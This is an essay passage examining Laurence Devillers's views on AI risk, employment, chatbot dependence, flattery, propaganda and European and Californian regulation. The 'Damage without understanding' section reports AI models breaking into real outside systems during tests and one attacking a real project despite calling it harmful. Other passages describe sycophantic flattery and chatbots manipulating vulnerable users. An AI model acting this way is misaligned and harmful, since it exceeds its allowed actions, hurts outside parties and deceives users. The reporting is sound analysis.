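Work gets much less space than school in these interviews. Devillers told DirectIndustry that few industrial companies take much interest in standards, although they need them to sell products that comply with the law. She also wants both engineers and users to learn some ethics before companies deploy the tools. She made no forecast about employment in that interview. Jourdin introduced the interview of 4 December 2026 as one about control and power.

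In December 2023, the lycée pupils asked whether intelligent robots might replace people. She answered, in the organisers' paraphrase, that machines have no consciousness and that humans always decide how to use them. This may reassure pupils who fear for humanity, but it is little help to a pupil who plans to become an accountant, because an employer can still decide to replace a bookkeeper with software that isn't conscious.

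Official opinion in France was also fairly calm at the time. The senator Corinne Narassiguin presented a report on AI at a session of OPECST, parliament's office for science and technology, recorded in *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). She described an apparent consensus that AI would transform tasks and occupations more than replace jobs. The French Treasury saw both positive and negative effects on employment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des effets de l'IA sur l'emploi potentiellement ambivalents*.

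Newer figures from an index called AI-LERT are less reassuring. The credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened and emerging jobs build the index from employers' advertisements on France Travail, the public employment service. Le Fil IA's *Métiers exposés à l’IA* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no human read before publication, summarises the results. Between the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and the third quarter of 2026, advertisements for an occupation 10 points more exposed to automation by AI fell 12.4% behind those for a less exposed one in the same sector.

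Linternaute's *AI-LERT* (2026) has a headline saying that hiring is already collapsing, but the 12.4% figure can't establish this because it measures a gap between more and less exposed occupations. If advertisements for the less exposed occupation had grown from 100 to 120, those for the more exposed one would still have grown from 100 to about 105. Comparing occupations within a sector removes the effect of shocks to the whole sector, but other changes after 2022, such as the end of a boom in hiring programmers, may have affected particular occupations. Even so, support jobs such as IT, human resources and accounting were nearly 30% below the level their sectors' trend would predict, and AI is probably part of the reason.

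The losses would fall unevenly. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports findings by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France. Women make up nearly 63% of the roughly 4.5 million French employees most exposed to generative AI, compared with 49.5% of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed. Exposure means that AI could do many of an employee's tasks, which may eliminate the job or only change it.

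Devillers wants schools to train the people who will succeed today's elite, but the AI-LERT figures also complicate this plan. In the second quarter of 2026 the gap was 14% for posts asking for less than a year's experience, 19.4% for one to two years and 16% for more than four. Engineers learn much of their trade in their first jobs, and if employers advertise fewer of those in IT, better lessons at the age of ten will not make up for the lost training.

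## Which dangers does she take seriously?

Five years before ChatGPT, Devillers already thought people were worrying about the wrong things in AI. In 2017 she published *Des robots et des hommes* ("Of Robots and People"), a book on social robots, which keep people company or help them at home. In *Intelligence artificielle*, a review of the book for Le Monde des Livres, Henne (2017) quoted her as saying that "sensational announcements" of machine supremacy "must not hide the ethical problems already present" (translated from French). The problems in the review include vulnerable people becoming dependent on a kindly robot, the intimate data it collects, and whether the designer or the user is responsible for a machine that learns.

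According to Dolbeau-Bandin's (2018) review, Devillers's book *Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité* held that robots equal or superior to humans were not coming soon. Dolbeau-Bandin liked the book but thought it said too little about people's attachment to objects. Devillers has since taken up that subject. In November 2025, after dismissing superintelligence as marketing, she spoke to DirectIndustry about suicides, manipulation and emotional dependence, meaning attachment to a chatbot strong enough to harm the user or displace human relationships.

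### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023 hundreds of people in AI and technology, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Any public reaction by Devillers to the letter, or to later warnings of human extinction, is hard to find. The Alliance Vita article on the letter cites her only on ChatGPT's sources.

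Devillers thinks that LLMs are not intelligent and that superintelligence is marketing. Her interviews suggest that this is why she wants attention and rules to focus on the chatbots that are hurting people today, though she does not set out the argument step by step.

Bengio accepts some of this. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explains that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, "which would be technically wrong". He thinks people misusing such systems is a more likely danger, and he says harm to people alive today is more tangible than long-term risk. But he wants to weigh every risk by its size and probability, including the risk of systems that do harm despite their programmers' objectives.

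They disagree about the probability of catastrophe, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a present harm is certain to kill 100 people a year, and a possible catastrophe has one chance in 10,000 each year of killing 10 million. The catastrophe's expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, ten times that of the present harm. If its chance is only one in a million, the expected toll falls to 10 and the present harm matters more. Devillers treats the probability as negligible because she thinks LLMs are reaching their limit. The results of 2026 undercut much of that reason, but they don't establish what the probability is, and the estimates people offer are personal judgements. Public Sénat's *Sens Public du 14 septembre 2026* (2026), for instance, opened its debate with a research manager at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

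Her argument about attention is stronger, since newspapers and parliaments can deal with only so many issues at once. But Bengio's proposals would also help with her concerns. He asks for more transparency, public oversight of the companies, and more research in the social sciences and humanities. He also says he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected speed of progress changed his mind.

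### Damage without understanding

Her argument is weakest where it moves from "not intelligent" to "not a danger of that kind". A system can do damage without understanding anything, because the damage depends on what the system can do and what it is connected to.

Several companies found this out during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

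A separate case is harder to reconcile with the view that understanding is what matters. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, but whatever understanding that answer shows, if any, did not stop the attacks.

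Public Sénat's *Face au développement de l'IA, l'Europe est-elle trop prudente ?* (2026) introduced the subject to French viewers as AIs that "escape to colonise websites" (translated from French). That is too dramatic, because the models were working on tasks people had set them. The incidents are also poor evidence of a coming extinction, but they don't fit Devillers's division between present harm and science fiction. They were real, they had nothing to do with lonely users, and they became possible because the models were more capable than she expected.

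Devillers says a chatbot cannot understand a desperate person but can do that person grave harm. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, sees a warning about superintelligence in the suicide of Adam Raine, an American teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for months. He told the Guardian in September 2025 that the case revealed basic problems in controlling the technology, as Milmo (2025) reported in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*. Devillers and Soares can both be right that developers do not fully control what their chatbots tell people. Soares's conclusion about extinction also requires systems to become far more powerful while control stays this poor.

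### Suicide and attachment

Devillers told DirectIndustry that "we've seen children commit suicide using these systems". Raine was one such child, and Sewell, a 14-year-old American, was another. Sewell killed himself in 2024 after falling in love with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to imitations of fictional figures. His mother, Megan Garcia, denounces the chatbots' "manipulation" in France 24's *AI*.

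It is harder to establish how far a chatbot caused a death. More than a billion people use AI, and in any group that large, tens of thousands would take their own lives each year even if chatbots had no effect. Counting deaths that followed chatbot use therefore proves little. The conversations are better evidence because they can show whether the program discouraged someone from seeking help or kept up a romance with a child in distress. A company can change either behaviour without waiting for proof that it was the decisive cause.

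Dependence is a wider problem. A year before her interview, the CNRS's ethics committee (COMETS, 2024) described how it begins when machines claim to detect a user's feelings and then display feelings of their own. Users start to think of the machine as benevolent and imagine a close, trusting relationship. COMETS saw benefits in such attachment but worried about addiction, control and less contact with other people. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) found similarly mixed results in research on chatbots, with some evidence that they relieve loneliness in the short term but also reports of dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

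The best figures for France come from a January 2026 survey of 3,000 people aged 15 and over by the research centre CRÉDOC. *L'IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?* (Hoibian, 2026) reports that 23% of people under 40 used an AI as psychological support, a friend or a lover. Of those with an AI friend, 39% said the relationship mattered a lot to them, as did 54% of those with an AI lover.

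The survey supports Devillers on attachment. On dependence it is mixed:

| Finding | Does it suggest dependence? |
|---|---|
| 40% of users often or always feel lonely, against 18% of everyone else | Possibly, but lonely people may be likelier to start |
| 17% of people with four or five of the ailments surveyed, such as insomnia and depression, use one, against 6% of those with none | Possibly, for the same reason |
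| Users see friends and family more often than average | No, if chatbots were displacing people one would expect the reverse |
| People with an AI lover are no likelier than average to be single | No |

Age may explain part of the third row, since users are younger than the population and young people tend to see their friends more. A single survey also cannot detect displacement, because it does not follow people over time. Researchers would have to ask the same people again a year later and compare those who had started using a chatbot with similar people who had not.

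The 23% also covers very different habits, from asking for comfort after a quarrel to having a love affair. Pillay (2026) reported in TIME that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to it at least monthly for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal matters. That figure covers only regular users and measures a habit rather than a relationship, so it can be much higher than CRÉDOC's without contradicting it.

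### From ELIZA to flattery

Devillers says chatbots appeal to people partly by making them feel understood. They "repeat key words you use and feed them back to you", she told DirectIndustry. She traces this trick to ELIZA, a 1966 program from MIT.

ELIZA searched a sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and inserted the rest into a template. If someone typed "my brother never calls me", it could ask why they thought their brother never called them. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, modelled it on a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers because such a therapist can reflect a patient's words without seeming to know anything about the world. People still became attached to it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

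An LLM has no rule for echoing its users, but it can learn to do so in the second stage of training, when developers reward the answers that people prefer, because people tend to prefer agreement. In the spring of 2025, an update made GPT-4o call its users geniuses and endorse their conspiracy theories, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*. Devillers calls the technique confirmation bias, but that term refers to the user's tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. The model is flattering the user, which is potentially worse than ELIZA's echo because the model can supply new arguments for the belief.

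She singled out ChatGPT-5 as closer to human empathy and among the worst for manipulation. This is an odd choice, because when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. But users' pleas for the old model's return are rather good evidence for her wider point about attachment.

Devillers wants technology companies to admit that their product "is not really intelligent", but the secretary's story raises a difficulty for this remedy. Hoibian compares attachment to an AI with a child's attachment to a soft toy, an idea from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. The child knows that the toy is not alive. If adults become attached to chatbots in the same way, the companies' admission will correct a false belief without weakening the attachment.

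### Chatbots and Russian sources

Manipulation can also be political, a point for which Devillers relied on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of chatbots and Ukraine. By her account, the chatbots were asked 300 questions, some neutral and others biased or harmful. She reported that ChatGPT performed worst, producing three times more "manipulative outputs" than the others that referred to sites, users or narratives relayed by Russian networks.

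However, a reference to a Russian site is not necessarily manipulation, since an answer may cite a state news agency to report Moscow's claims or rebut them. The count also depends on how many sources a chatbot gives. Suppose one link in nine is Russian for two chatbots, but one lists nine links per answer and the other lists three. The first will produce three times as many Russian links without being less reliable. A fair comparison requires the share of answers that present a false claim as true.

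A user who asks a loaded question may get sources that support its premise, so flattery and propaganda could reinforce each other. This deserves attention in a country approaching a presidential election, particularly because, according to the Goethe-Institut, researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne found AI systems nearly twice as effective as humans at persuading people in controlled discussions.

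### What the laws contain

Devillers thinks Europe "was misled" when it wrote the AI Act. In her account, it placed chatbots in a "moderate risk" category and addressed dependence only by forbidding subliminal manipulation.

The Act is broader than that. Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities because of age, disability or poverty. The ban applies if the system distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, even if the company did not intend it. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and this duty is what people usually mean by "moderate" or "limited" risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

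Her complaint that the Act is "not precise enough" is nevertheless fair. If a man talks to a chatbot for three hours every night and gradually drops his friends, a court would struggle to identify the technique that distorted his behaviour. No rule in the Act targets emotional dependence, and the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine would not have helped Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew she was.

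Classifying chatbots as high-risk would require companies to check for foreseeable harm to health before selling them. It would also burden harmless programs, including railway information systems like those Devillers built in the 1990s. Rules on particular designs might work better. Hoibian asks whether the state should regulate chatbots that call themselves "I", promise to speak frankly or tell users they are perfectly right.

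For Devillers the better model is California. She told DirectIndustry that a law passed there on 13 October and due to take effect on 1 July 2026 would require companion chatbots to prevent emotional dependence, encode emotional data appropriately and avoid "loneliness bias". She has the first date right, since the governor signed the law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. But it took effect on 1 January 2026, and its contents are more modest:

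- Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services.
- They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled.
- They must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.
- People whom a violation injures can sue.

SB 243 imposes no general duty to prevent dependence and sets no special rules for encoding emotional data. But it is more specific than the AI Act about suicide, so her comparison holds on the most important point. In France, however, a referral may not lead to care because, as Hoibian notes, nearly a quarter of psychiatrists' posts in public hospitals are vacant.

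The Californian law also focuses on companion chatbots. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind such policies, that lonely users deliberately seek comfort from dedicated companion chatbots. If they are right, legislators should give at least as much attention to ordinary assistants, and Devillers's habit of discussing ChatGPT and companion chatbots together makes sense.

### Why she wants standards too

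Devillers wants technical standards as well as laws and ethics. A law can forbid a chatbot to foster dependence, for example, but engineers need to know what to measure. A standard could require evaluators to say goodbye to a chatbot 1,000 times and count the replies that try to keep them talking, and it could limit how many are allowed. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so the company and the regulator can work from the same criteria.

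However, industry writes most of these standards, and the companies that take part may prefer lenient tests. Her third pillar, ethics education, helps here because engineers and users who have learned some ethics are better placed to notice when a product passes the test and still treats people badly. She also once hoped that buyers would use an ethics index to choose tools, but conceded in 2025 that this "hasn't happened".

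### The warning of December 2026

The headline of Devillers's Public Sénat interview of 4 December 2026 quotes her warning of "major risks". Jourdin introduces the interview by asking whether AI can escape its creators, whether machines will be more intelligent than humans, and who will hold power in a world that AI dominates.

Those are the programme's questions, and the channel had been asking other guests similar ones since September. They aren't evidence that Devillers now fears superintelligence. The sentence in the headline doesn't specify the risks or the safeguards, and she could have said it in 2017 about a robot that tells its owner "I love you".
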